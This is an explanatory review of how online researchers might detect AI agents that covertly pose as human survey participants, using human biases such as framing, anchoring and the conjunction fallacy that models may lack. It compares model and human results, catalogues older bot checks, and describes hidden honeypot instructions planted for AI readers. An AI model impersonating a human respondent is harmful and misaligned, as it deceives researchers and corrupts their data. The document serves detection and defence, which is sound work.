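# Detecting covert AI participants by the human biases they lack

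## AI agents that pose as people, and the human biases they may lack

Social scientists routinely run surveys and experiments online. They recruit participants through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), pay them a small fee, and usually never see or speak to them. This leaves room for covert AI participants, which are AI systems that answer or post where others assume a person is doing so. They can also appear in online forums and public consultations. One proposed way to detect them draws on the psychology of judgment. People make certain errors so predictably that a respondent who makes none of them may be a machine.

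A researcher who downloads the results of an online survey has only a table of answers, and perhaps some timing data, from which to judge whether a person produced each row. For two decades the working rule was that "careful, coherent responding is good data", as *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts it. The preprint *Synthetic respondents and the illusion of human data* notes that researchers also took coherence as evidence that a person had taken part. That assumption no longer holds, because AI agents can pass nearly all of the conventional quality checks. In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College built one whose survey answers were indistinguishable from a person's, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

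### The systems behind the answers

How developers build these systems affects which human errors the systems make. Developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, which produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a base model. A base language model does little besides predict text. In post-training, developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want, reward outputs that people prefer, and, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, reward answers that a computer can verify as correct. The result is a chat assistant, or a reasoning model that works through a problem in explicit steps before it answers. An AI agent is such a model connected to software that lets it operate web pages and carry out tasks by itself.

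A base model learns from human writing, so it can pick up human patterns of error. Post-training that rewards correct answers plausibly reduces these errors. A test that looks for missing errors depends on post-training having a stronger influence than human writing on the error being tested.

### How AI enters a study

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, sort the involvement of large language models (LLMs) in studies into three variants, which they first proposed in a 2025 preprint. In partial mediation, a person takes the study but uses a chatbot for some of it, such as translating the instructions, improving the wording of an answer, or getting advice on how to earn the highest payment. In full delegation, an agent completes the study from the consent form to the last question, and the person steps in, if at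 all, only when the agent gets stuck. Rilla, Werner and colleagues stress that there is no clear cutoff between these two variants.

Their remaining variant, spillover, can occur without any AI in the study. People change their behaviour because they expect AI to be present, because earlier use of chatbots has altered how they write and think, or because norms about acceptable use have changed. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports experimental evidence that such expectations matter. In an auction experiment, 1,395 Prolific participants from the UK competed harder against a rival labelled "human" and held back against one labelled as an optimising machine.

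Other researchers classify AI use differently. Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026), in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, rank the threat by scale, from individuals who want help with their wording to custom agents that impersonate participants in bulk, a level they describe as speculative. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, stress the difference between an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it a link and one that operates inside a managed panel, where it would need a credible account history and would have to get past the platform's monitoring. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) distinguishes between using a chatbot to revise one's own text and using it to generate the whole answer.

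In a missing-bias test, the absence of a human bias counts as evidence that a respondent is an AI. The test works best under full delegation, because the model then answers every question, including those designed to provoke the bias. It cannot distinguish between Rothschild and colleagues' two types of agent, since both may give the same answers; only account records could.

When a person uses a chatbot for only some of the questions, the result of a missing-bias test depends on which ones. Someone who has a chatbot write a paragraph of free text but guesses the height of a mountain unaided will tend to show the usual error and pass. Someone who pastes the mountain question into the chatbot may fail, despite being human. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* points out that chatbot-written free text can also hide a participant's inattention. A missing-bias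 test would not reveal that inattention.

The test has nothing to detect in cases of spillover, but spillover may still distort its result. Participants who suspect that a study contains trick questions for bots may answer more warily, and this wariness may reduce the bias they show. Rilla and colleagues warn of a similar feedback effect, in which tighter controls against delegation make participants more suspicious that AI is present.

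### Three predictable errors

Three effects come up repeatedly in proposals of this kind.

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described in different words. A patient may accept an operation when told that 90 in 100 people survive it, but refuse the same operation when told that 10 in 100 die.

An anchoring effect occurs when an estimate shifts towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. People who first consider whether Mount Everest is higher or lower than 45,000 feet tend to give larger estimates of its height than people who first consider 2,000 feet.

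Probability incoherence means that a set of probability judgments breaks the rules of probability. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 40%, which add up to 110% when they must add up to 100%.

All three are bias signatures, which are systematic departures from a rational standard that people reliably show in a given task. The term also covers preferences that no standard prescribes. Capacity signatures, by contrast, are patterns people show that good performance also requires, such as higher accuracy on easier trials. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through ten behavioural experiments in a web browser, distinguishes the two when scoring agents. The distinction matters for detection because a capable agent may produce capacity signatures simply by doing the task well, but could be expected to lack bias signatures.

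### The argument and its weak points

The reasoning behind a missing-bias test has four steps:

1. People show effect X.
2. AI models do not show X.
3. This respondent does not show X.
4. So this respondent is probably an AI model.

Evidence for the second step dates back to the first chat assistants. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave models the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, made errors much like people's. Its successors ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them, and Hagendorff and Fabi called their performance "hyperrational".

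Researchers had already used the argument in reverse. In the summer of 2018, a wave of poor data on MTurk led many of them to suspect bots. In *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman studied workers who submitted most of their tasks through server farms, which hide a user's true location. They randomly assigned these workers, and a comparison group of ordinary ones, to the low or the high Everest anchor. The anchor shifted estimates in both groups. Moss and Litman took this as a sign that the suspicious workers were people because, as far as they knew, bots could not be primed in this way. Every worker also passed a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs), and 89% of the suspicious group called a pictured eggplant a "brinjal", the Indian English word. Moss and Litman work for CloudResearch, which sells tools for blocking such workers, but the pieces of evidence agree. Their reasoning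 about anchors was sound for the simple scripts of 2018, but applying it to language models requires a new test of whether anchors shift the models' estimates.

The argument can fail here first, because models may show X. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the human-like biases that earlier studies found in models to their training data. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews research on models as consumers and finds behaviour that ranges from human biases to more economically rational choices, and in some respects overshoots the human pattern. For example, models choose more consistently than people in gambling-like tasks but are more susceptible to nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. *CogArena*'s agents also reproduced some human patterns that good performance does not require. The second step therefore holds,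 if at all, for a particular effect and set of models.

An answer can lack a human bias without being rational. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) put sixteen questions from psychology experiments to four models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all since superseded. It sorted each answer as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are), or other. Answers in the "other" category lack the human bias, and so do answers from people who click at random. A test that flags every answer without the bias will therefore flag those people as well as AI agents, while a test that flags only rational answers will miss agents that err in unfamiliar ways.

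The second weak point is that many people may not show a given human bias. In Moss and Litman's data, the anchoring effect was much smaller among the server-farm workers than in the comparison group, and the workers' estimates of Everest's height were far closer to the true figure of 29,029 feet. This was probably because they lived in India, near Nepal, and knew the mountain. A rule that flagged weak anchoring would have wrongly flagged these real people.

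The same study also shows a difficulty with the third step. Each worker saw only one anchor, so the effect shows up only as a difference between two groups. A single estimate of 30,000 feet is not enough to tell whether the anchor influenced the person who gave it. A test of individuals needs either several questions per person or a task in which one person's answers can contradict each other, such as judging probabilities.

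Finally, models may learn to show human biases. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* describes how Binz and Schulz further trained language models on data from psychological experiments and obtained accurate models of human behaviour. Tests can also go out of date. Rodriguez and Oppenheimer proposed a set of psychological tests for bots in 2024, but *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) noted that current models could already solve them. Imitation has been uneven so far. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) had models answer in the roles of people from different backgrounds. The models varied their stated preferences plausibly from role to role, but the differences largely disappeared on multi-step problems, where the statistical test detected none for GPT-5. The paper suggests using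 such problems to detect AI participants for as long as models cannot sustain realistic human limitations.

All three weaknesses affect the share of AI agents that lack a bias, the share of people who lack it, or both. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of agents and 30% of people lack a particular bias. An agent is then three times as likely as a person to lack it. If only 60% of agents built on newer models lack the bias, the ratio falls to two. If the human participants are also experts, and half of them lack the bias, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the test is close to useless. The probability that a flagged respondent is an AI depends on both this ratio and the share of all respondents that are AIs.

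### Why older checks looked for the opposite

Bot checks in online research developed in response to bad data. *Attack of the bots* describes a survey of men who have sex with men that drew 13 responses in six months and then, once the link spread on social media, more than 500 in one hour. The researchers judged the first 13 to be genuine because the answers were consistent, logical and thoughtful. They identified likely bots by illogical answers, internal contradictions and repetition. For example, 24 respondents gave an identical answer to a question about how using apps made them feel. *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys* lists similar methods, such as searching for nonsense, duplicates and odd completion times, or asking for both age and year of birth to see whether the two agree.

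These checks suited simple scripts and inattentive people. Anders and colleagues observe that designers meant them to catch inattention and misunderstanding. Across four studies over five years, *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* traces most of the data-quality problems in online panels to fraudulent human users outside the United States. A capable agent does not make the mistakes that such checks detect, because it reads every instruction and remembers the age it gave on page one.

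A scoping review, *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research*, classifies three technical checks as no longer effective: reCAPTCHA (Google's version of the CAPTCHA), timing checks and honeypots. A honeypot is a question or instruction that people cannot see but software can read. In one of their studies, Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction to mention the word "hazelnut". Sixteen participants did so, but only two of them were also suspicious by reCAPTCHA's behavioural rating, on which they had low scores.

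CAPTCHAs and their successors target machines directly by setting tasks that are easy for people and hard for software. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025) extends the idea to images with embedded visual illusions. *Brief Commentary* calls survey questions of this sort cognitive traps. Anders and colleagues use one in their laboratory that resembles a famous illusion, in which two equal circles appear to differ in size because of the circles around them. In their version, the two circles do differ. People see this at once, but the agents judged them equal, as if they had recognised the illusion and given the textbook answer.

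All of these checks count a wrong answer against the respondent. A missing-bias test instead flags respondents who get the question right or whose judgments are too consistent. It most resembles the reverse shibboleth, a question that is easy for a language model and very hard for nearly all people, which *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* includes among its twelve detection tests. Few honest people should fail a reverse shibboleth, because it detects an ability that almost nobody has. Many people make the error that a missing-bias test checks for, but some avoid it, so the test is most likely to wrongly flag careful and well-informed participants, whom attention checks were meant to keep in the sample.

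## Choosing an effect: which human biases current models lack, share or exaggerate

A missing-bias test needs an effect that people show and current AI models do not, and few effects fit cleanly. Depending on the task, a model may lack a human bias, share it, exaggerate it, or reach a similar overall result through different choices. A model that shares or exaggerates the bias will pass as human. If only the overall result is similar, the different choices can still reveal an AI, provided the test records each one as well as the total.

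### Beliefs and preferences

Whether a model shows a bias depends partly on whether the question concerns a belief or a preference. *Behavioral Economics of AI* has ten questions about beliefs, which ask what is true or likely and have a correct answer under logic or probability theory. They cover errors such as the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails after a run of heads), the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone), anchoring and overconfidence. The other six questions, about preferences, ask what the respondent would choose and cover attitudes to risk, loss and delay.

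One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, the respondent has been given $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of winning $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the respondent has been given $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both parts offer the same choice of final sums, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first part and the gamble in the second. This switch violates expected utility theory, the paper's standard of rational choice, under which only final wealth should matter.

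The researchers put each question 100 times to each of twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All twelve came out between 2022 and 2024, so their individual scores are now history. The four large, advanced models in the set gave these results:

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
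| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

The direction of change between models is more useful today than the scores themselves. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, while the newer Claude 3 Opus did so for four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two belief questions correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Across the four families, the advanced models were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give a human-like answer to a preference question, and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer to a belief question. Larger models also gave more human-like preference answers and more rational belief answers than smaller ones, but the difference in preference answers was not statistically significant.

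*Behavioral Economics of AI* offers two conjectures about the cause. Training on human feedback may make a model's preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power may help it answer questions about beliefs correctly. If both are right, belief questions should become more useful for a missing-bias test as models improve, and preference questions less useful.

The four large models agreed completely on a few questions. All of them avoided the gambler's fallacy and the conjunction fallacy in every run. More recently, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Imannezhad et al., 2026) found conjunction errors in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of people's, so GPT-5 was about twice as likely as a person to give a judgment free of the error. All four large models also showed ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown odds,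 in every run. Most people show it too, so it is useless for telling people and models apart.

The models' answers also varied little between runs. In 52 of the 64 combinations of large model and question, all 100 responses fell into the same category. A hundred agents may therefore give answers that are too uniform to look human, even if any single answer would pass. Some of the uniformity probably comes from the method, since every run used the same prompt and a moderate randomness setting.

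A model can also avoid a bias on an easy belief question but show it on a harder one. In the same study, models saw a chart of a fluctuating series and forecast its future values. People tend to overestimate how long a high or low value will persist. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were largely accurate one step ahead, but five steps ahead they overestimated persistence much as people do. Making a question harder to provoke more human errors may therefore provoke the same errors in models.

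### Biases that models exaggerate

Some models react to framing far more strongly than people appear to. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used scenarios such as a disease outbreak that threatens 600 people. One option saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The certain option is worded either as a gain (200 people will be saved) or as a loss (400 will die). The framing gap is the share of choices of the certain option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording.

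All six models had large gaps when they answered directly, without reading anything further, from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the certain option in 84% of runs with gain wording and 5% with loss wording. Among 198 students who faced similar choices, the gap was 19 points for decisions made after reading little or no extra information. The comparison is rough because the students saw the gain scenarios first and the loss scenarios later, on different topics, so order and topic may account for part of the 19 points.

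An agent built on one of these models would pass a test that uses this task to look for a missing bias. Exaggeration is also hard to detect in a single respondent, because a person who switches from the certain option to the gamble gives the same two answers as a model that nearly always switches. It would be visible in a group if almost every account in a suspicious cluster switched while only some of the other participants did.

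The size of the gap also depended on how much the models read before choosing. When Chandramouli and Gernand let them open as many as four cards with further details, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of these details counted against the gamble, which could explain some of the reductions. Still, placing background text before a framing question in a survey may change the result.

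Models also show an exaggerated effect in the Stroop task, in which participants must name a colour and ignore a word that may name a different one. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of this and twelve other psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with existing human data. When the word conflicted with the colour, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, while the models' average fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. On those trials, the models gave the distracting word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

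This difference largely disappears in larger models. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate by only about 4 points more than it did in people, a difference that could be due to chance. Three of the nine showed more interference than people. A Stroop question might therefore expose an agent that runs on a small model, because it would make more errors than a person, but it would probably miss one that runs on a large model.

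Hou and colleagues' word-list task gives a more stable difference between people and models. Participants study the same 16 words five times and recall them after each round. People remembered 7.2 words in the first round and gained about 1.5 words per round. Models recalled 13.5 words in the first round and then lost about 0.3 per round. All nine of the largest models improved less than people, and on average they did not improve. The models were also worse at recognition, accepting 28.1% of new words as words from the list, against 4.3% for people.

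The curve was flat because the written list stayed in the text the model could read, so the task did not measure memory. An agent in a real survey may produce the same curve if its software keeps earlier pages, and a different one if it does not. A person who copies the list down will also recall nearly everything in the first round.

Time pressure raises a similar problem in the go/no-go task, where participants respond to one colour and hold back for another. People responded wrongly on 21.4% of the trials where they should have held back, while none of the nine largest models ever did. The missing deadline in the models' text version may explain the difference, since Hou and colleagues did not give that version to any people. They also did not test closed commercial models, which many covert AI participants may run on.

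### Similar totals, different behaviour

Models and people can show the same bias in their total choices even though they make those choices in different ways. To study learning from experience, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had 110 people and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options for 100 rounds. After each round, the participant saw what both options had paid.

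In one task, option A always gave 0 points. Option B gave 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points per round. People still chose B 71% of the time, as if they gave the rare loss too little weight. The models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received the history of earlier rounds. By these totals, the models share and even exaggerate the human bias.

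The resemblance disappears when choices are compared round by round. The models showed a strong recency effect, mostly choosing whichever option had paid more in the previous round. Across four tasks, that rule matched 78% to 91% of their choices, compared with 67% of people's. After a large loss from B, the models avoided B for one round and then went back to it, so the rare loss had little influence on the total.

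Horowitz and Plonsky found two reactions to the rare loss in people that they did not find in the models. First, the loss made people more likely to change options, even when a change made little sense. Of the people who had chosen A and then saw B lose 10 points, 58% switched to B in the next round, compared with 48% after B had made its usual small gain. Second, the influence of the loss on people's choices was weakest three rounds after it happened and then grew again. Both models are now out of date, so a designer would have to repeat the experiment with current ones. The 100-round task is also long for a survey, taking people 4.6 minutes on average.

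Hou and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the n-back task, where participants decide whether a letter matches the one shown two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which seem to match but do not. Both people and models wrongly reported a match more often for lures than for ordinary non-matching letters. However, the models also made this error on 32.8% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7.1% for people. Seven of the nine largest models still showed this excess. A test that scored only the difference between lures and ordinary letters would not detect it.

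The sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing plan because of what they have already put into it, may also have a different basis in models. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents research questions about invented facts, along with a record of ten earlier steps that either followed a dead end or were neutral. The dead-end record made agents less likely to change strategy in eight of the nine models tested, by 3.6 to 63.5 percentage points. Xiao and Yu cite a classic account that attributes the human effect to personal responsibility for the failing plan, but their agents behaved much the same whether the record described the earlier work as their own or as someone else's. The study had no human group, so it cannot show whether people would have reacted differently to the same records.

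### Why results for framing and anchoring conflict

Framing and anchoring are the best-known biases in this field, but the evidence about them is the least consistent. The large framing gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand found came from models that answered directly. They report that Ge and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that framing swayed conversational models but not reasoning models. That would suggest that reasoning models lack the framing bias, so a framing test can detect agents that use them.

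Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no such rule. He used 30 management scenarios to test six biases in seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with the biasing detail, and he measured bias as the shift in a model's average answer between the two. Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning, and longer chains of reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift.

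In Kraishan's scenarios, framing moved the models' answers in the opposite direction to the one expected from people. Because the effect was reversed rather than absent, a test that looks for any unusual shift would flag these models but not a person who gives the same answers whatever the framing. A test that looks only for the human shift would flag both. But each bias had only five scenarios, and Kraishan took the human direction from an existing benchmark without testing people himself.

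Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. Chandramouli and Gernand asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, in scenarios modelled on a famous experiment. Kraishan asked for ratings on a 7- or 11-point scale in a business setting. Both call the result a framing effect, but a finding about one task is weak evidence about the other.

The size of a framing effect also depends on the model. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, described a vote in two ways. Option A guarantees the voter's survival, while option B is safe only if enough others choose it. One wording stressed individual survival and the other stressed that everyone would live if most chose B. The change of wording raised the share choosing B by 90 percentage points in Anthropic's Claude models, 65 in OpenAI's GPT models and 18 in xAI's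 Grok models. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only five runs per model and wording, and the study had no human comparison. Still, with differences this large, a framing test could catch an agent built on one company's model and miss the same agent built on another's.

The evidence on anchoring is also mixed. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted an anchor in all 100 runs, Llama 3 70B followed it in all 100, and Claude 3 Opus followed it in 57. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* reviews later studies with conflicting results. Huang and colleagues (2025) found weaker anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, and Takenami and colleagues (2025) found the same for reasoning models in price negotiations. Lou and Sun (2026) found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were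 told to ignore the anchor. Of the six biases in Kraishan's experiment, only anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans.

Xiao and Yu's results show how much the setting can change the outcome. They use "anchoring" in a slightly different sense, to mean the influence of whichever document comes first in a list of search results. When agents had to search for evidence and open documents themselves, putting a misleading document first made them more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear result. When the agents received all the evidence at once, the effect nearly vanished in nine of the ten models. The set included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, so order effects still occur in newer models.

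In the same study, recent models from different companies differed greatly in one kind of confirmation bias. When the user suggested a wrong hypothesis, accuracy fell by more than 40 points in both versions of GPT-5.6 but hardly changed in Claude Opus 5. A test based on this bias would classify GPT-5.6 as human and Claude Opus 5 as AI.

### Why assistants diverge from people

Post-training is the main suspected cause of the differences between models' biases and people's. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. The paper scores a model as more human-like the more probability the model assigns to the responses that participants actually gave, including their mistakes.

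Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison between base models and post-trained versions of the same models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average effect, measured as Cohen's d, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values.

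The gap has grown with each generation of Qwen's instruction-following models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people. The gap has therefore grown because post-training now moves models further from human behaviour, not because newer models contain less information about it. Further training can also have the opposite effect. Centaur, a model trained on human experimental data, predicted people better.

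Reasoning tasks and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, showed the largest losses. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suspect that training for correct answers overwrites human errors, which fits the finding that models have become more rational on belief questions. The losses cannot be fully explained by post-trained models giving less varied answers and so missing the noise in human behaviour, because their single most likely answer also matched people's less often than before.

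These average effects are all small, and they measure prediction rather than detection. For scale, if a detector's scores for people and AIs followed bell curves with equal spread and averages 0.14 standard deviations apart, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random AI as more AI-like than a random person) would be about 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. But Psych-201 averages over many tasks, and a well-chosen task could separate people from models far better.

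Giving a model a persona did not close the gap. When Binz and colleagues added facts about each participant, such as age, gender, nationality, education and answers to questionnaires, the accuracy of the predictions barely changed (by between -0.02 and 0.02). *Behavioral Economics of AI* found a similarly weak effect on the older models' own answers. Telling them to respond as ordinary retail investors made their preferences about 4 percentage points less rational and had no detectable effect on their beliefs. An agent that claims to be a 35-year-old nurse may thus invent a plausible biography and still reason as it would without the persona. However, Binz and colleagues note that personas can make answers look more human across a whole population, even if they do not help to predict any individual.

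Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a much sharper contrast, but only in some settings. They compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions (which they call "aligned") predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games involving bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated choices between cooperation and conflict. Base models predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The advantage persisted when both versions of a model received identical prompts.

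In one-shot games the result reversed. Post-trained models were the better predictors by about four to one, and by about two to one on choices between simple lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training trains models to predict the behaviour that people approve of. This works well enough for a single decision, but over several rounds people retaliate, return favours and respond to an opponent's record, which the post-trained models predict less well.

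Two findings count against using a single gamble to test for a missing bias. Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predict people's lottery choices relatively well, and *Behavioral Economics of AI* reports that, on preference questions, advanced models increasingly make the same irrational choices as people. A task with several rounds looks more promising, and the recency effect that Horowitz and Plonsky found supports this. But Shapira and colleagues warn that predicting a player is different from playing the game. A model that fails to predict human retaliation might still retaliate, so the test would have to measure what agents do.

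Older evidence also suggests that post-training does not simply remove bias. Kraishan cites Itzhak and colleagues (2024), who found that training models to follow instructions could introduce biases that the base models lacked. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine early models on changes to the wording or layout of survey questions that are known to trigger biases in people, such as acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement the question contains. Models trained on human feedback generally reacted less than base models to these changes, but more to spelling errors and scrambled letters, which do not affect people's answers. Those models are long out of date, but the study suggests that a designer could look for reactions that people do not have as well as for biases that models lack.

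### Comparing the candidates

Conjunction errors have the best support among the effects that fit into a few survey questions, because people often make them and capable models mostly do not. Tasks with many rounds may separate people from models more sharply, but the evidence comes from small, old or open-weight models. For every effect, a designer needs to measure people and the models that agents currently use again, with the exact wording of the planned test.

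| Effect | Size in people | Behaviour of models | Stability across models | Suitability for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Errors in 58.5% of judgments | Errors in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments; none in four large models from 2023–24 | Good among large models so far | Promising, but many people also avoid the error |
| Gambler's fallacy | The most common answer in the original research | Absent in four large models from 2023–24 | Good in those models; newer ones need testing | Worth retesting; people who know the fallacy may avoid it |
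| Framing effect | About 19 points in one student sample, with order and topic mixed in | From 27 to 79 points in direct answers; absent or reversed in other studies | Poor | Weak unless the designer tests the exact wording on current models |
| Anchoring effect | Clear in ordinary MTurk workers; much smaller in people who knew the answer | Often present, sometimes absent | Poor | Weak as a missing-bias test |
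| Ambiguity aversion | Most people show it | Present in every run of four large models from 2023–24 | Good in those models | Unsuitable, because models share it |
| Stroop interference | 5 points more errors | 37 points on average; about 9 in the largest open-weight models | Poor; it shrinks with size | May expose small models by their excess errors |
| Improvement on a repeated word list | About 1.5 words per round | Slight decline on average; no improvement in the largest open-weight models | Good in open-weight models | Promising if agents keep earlier pages; people who take notes may fail |
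| Wrong responses in the go/no-go task | 21.4% of trials | None in the nine largest open-weight models | Good among those nine | Uncertain until people and agents take the same timed version |
| Switching after a surprise | 58% switched to the risky option after its rare loss, against 48% after its usual gain | Absent in two small models from 2024 | Unknown for current models | Promising for groups, but needs many rounds |
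| Sunk-cost effect | Not measured alongside the agents | Between 0 and 63.5 points less switching after a dead end | Poor | Unsuitable without a human comparison |

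## Testing with framing and anchoring

A framing effect, like the anchoring effect in the Everest estimates, normally appears only as a difference between groups that saw different versions of a question. A test must therefore either assess whole samples or ask each person several questions.

A single answer to a framing question can't show whether a respondent is human. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to choose between a certain option and a gamble in an outbreak threatening 600 people. Of the 152 who read the gain wording (200 people will be saved), 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the 155 who read the loss wording (400 will die), a framing effect of 50 percentage points. But a single respondent who chooses the certain option under the gain wording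 could be a person influenced by the wording, a person who always prefers certainty, or an AI.

Tversky and Kahneman's study had a between-person design, in which each person sees one version and researchers compare groups. In a within-person design, each person answers questions of both kinds and researchers compare that person's answers. A between-person design can estimate how many AIs a sample contains, but identifying which participants are AIs requires a within-person design.

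### Estimating the share of AI in a sample

Suppose a share p of the respondents are AIs. Random assignment puts roughly the same share in the gain group and the loss group. In each group, the proportion choosing the certain option is then a weighted average of the proportions among people and among AIs, with weights 1 − p and p. Subtracting the loss group's average from the gain group's gives

observed effect = (1 − p) × human effect + p × AI effect

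and solving for p gives

p = (human effect − observed effect) / (human effect − AI effect).

If people show the classic effect of 50 points, AIs show none and the observed effect is 45, then the estimated AI share, p, is 5/50, or 10%. With 500 respondents per version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39.5 to 50.5 points for the observed effect and from about −1% to 21% for p. Since p can't be negative, the result is compatible with anything from no AI respondents to about one in five. Estimating p to within 5 percentage points would take about 2,400 respondents per version.

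This calculation treats the human effect of 50 points as exact, but Tversky and Kahneman's groups were small, and their result has a margin of error of about 10 points. Allowing for that widens the interval for p to roughly −11% to 31%.

More seriously, 50 points is probably far too high for most samples. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that used problems like the original. On average, 63% of participants chose the certain option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording, a difference of 22 points. A later study by DeKay and colleagues, also in the review, found a difference of about 26 points across many variations of the problem. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff et al., 2014) repeated the experiment in 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people and found a Cohen's d of 0.60,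 about half the original 1.13.

A designer who assumes an effect of 50 points in humans and zero in AI would estimate that 48% of an entirely human sample is AI if the human effect were actually 26 points. The table shows this error and several others under the same assumptions.

| True situation | Human effect | AI effect | True AI share | Observed effect | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
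| Both assumptions hold | 50 | 0 | 10% | 45 | 10% |
| AIs exaggerate the effect | 50 | 80 | 10% | 53 | −6% |
| AIs match people | 50 | 50 | 10% | 50 | 0% |
| AIs show a reversed effect | 50 | −20 | 10% | 43 | 14% |
| People show a smaller effect, no AI present | 26 | n/a | 0% | 26 | 48% |
| People show a smaller effect, AIs exaggerate it | 26 | 80 | 10% | 31.4 | 37% |

In the last two rows, adding AIs to the sample makes the estimate fall. An effect of 80 points is realistic for some models, since Llama 4 Maverick's gap in direct answers was 79. An AI effect equal to the human one is worse for the designer than an exaggerated one, because the correct formula divides by zero when the two effects are equal, and no sample size can recover p. In the voting task used by Wang and Zhang, DeepSeek models shifted by exactly 50 points and GLM models by 47, although nobody has shown that these figures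 apply to the disease problem. If the AIs in a survey run on several models, the AI effect in the formula is the average across those AIs, and the designer will rarely know the mix.

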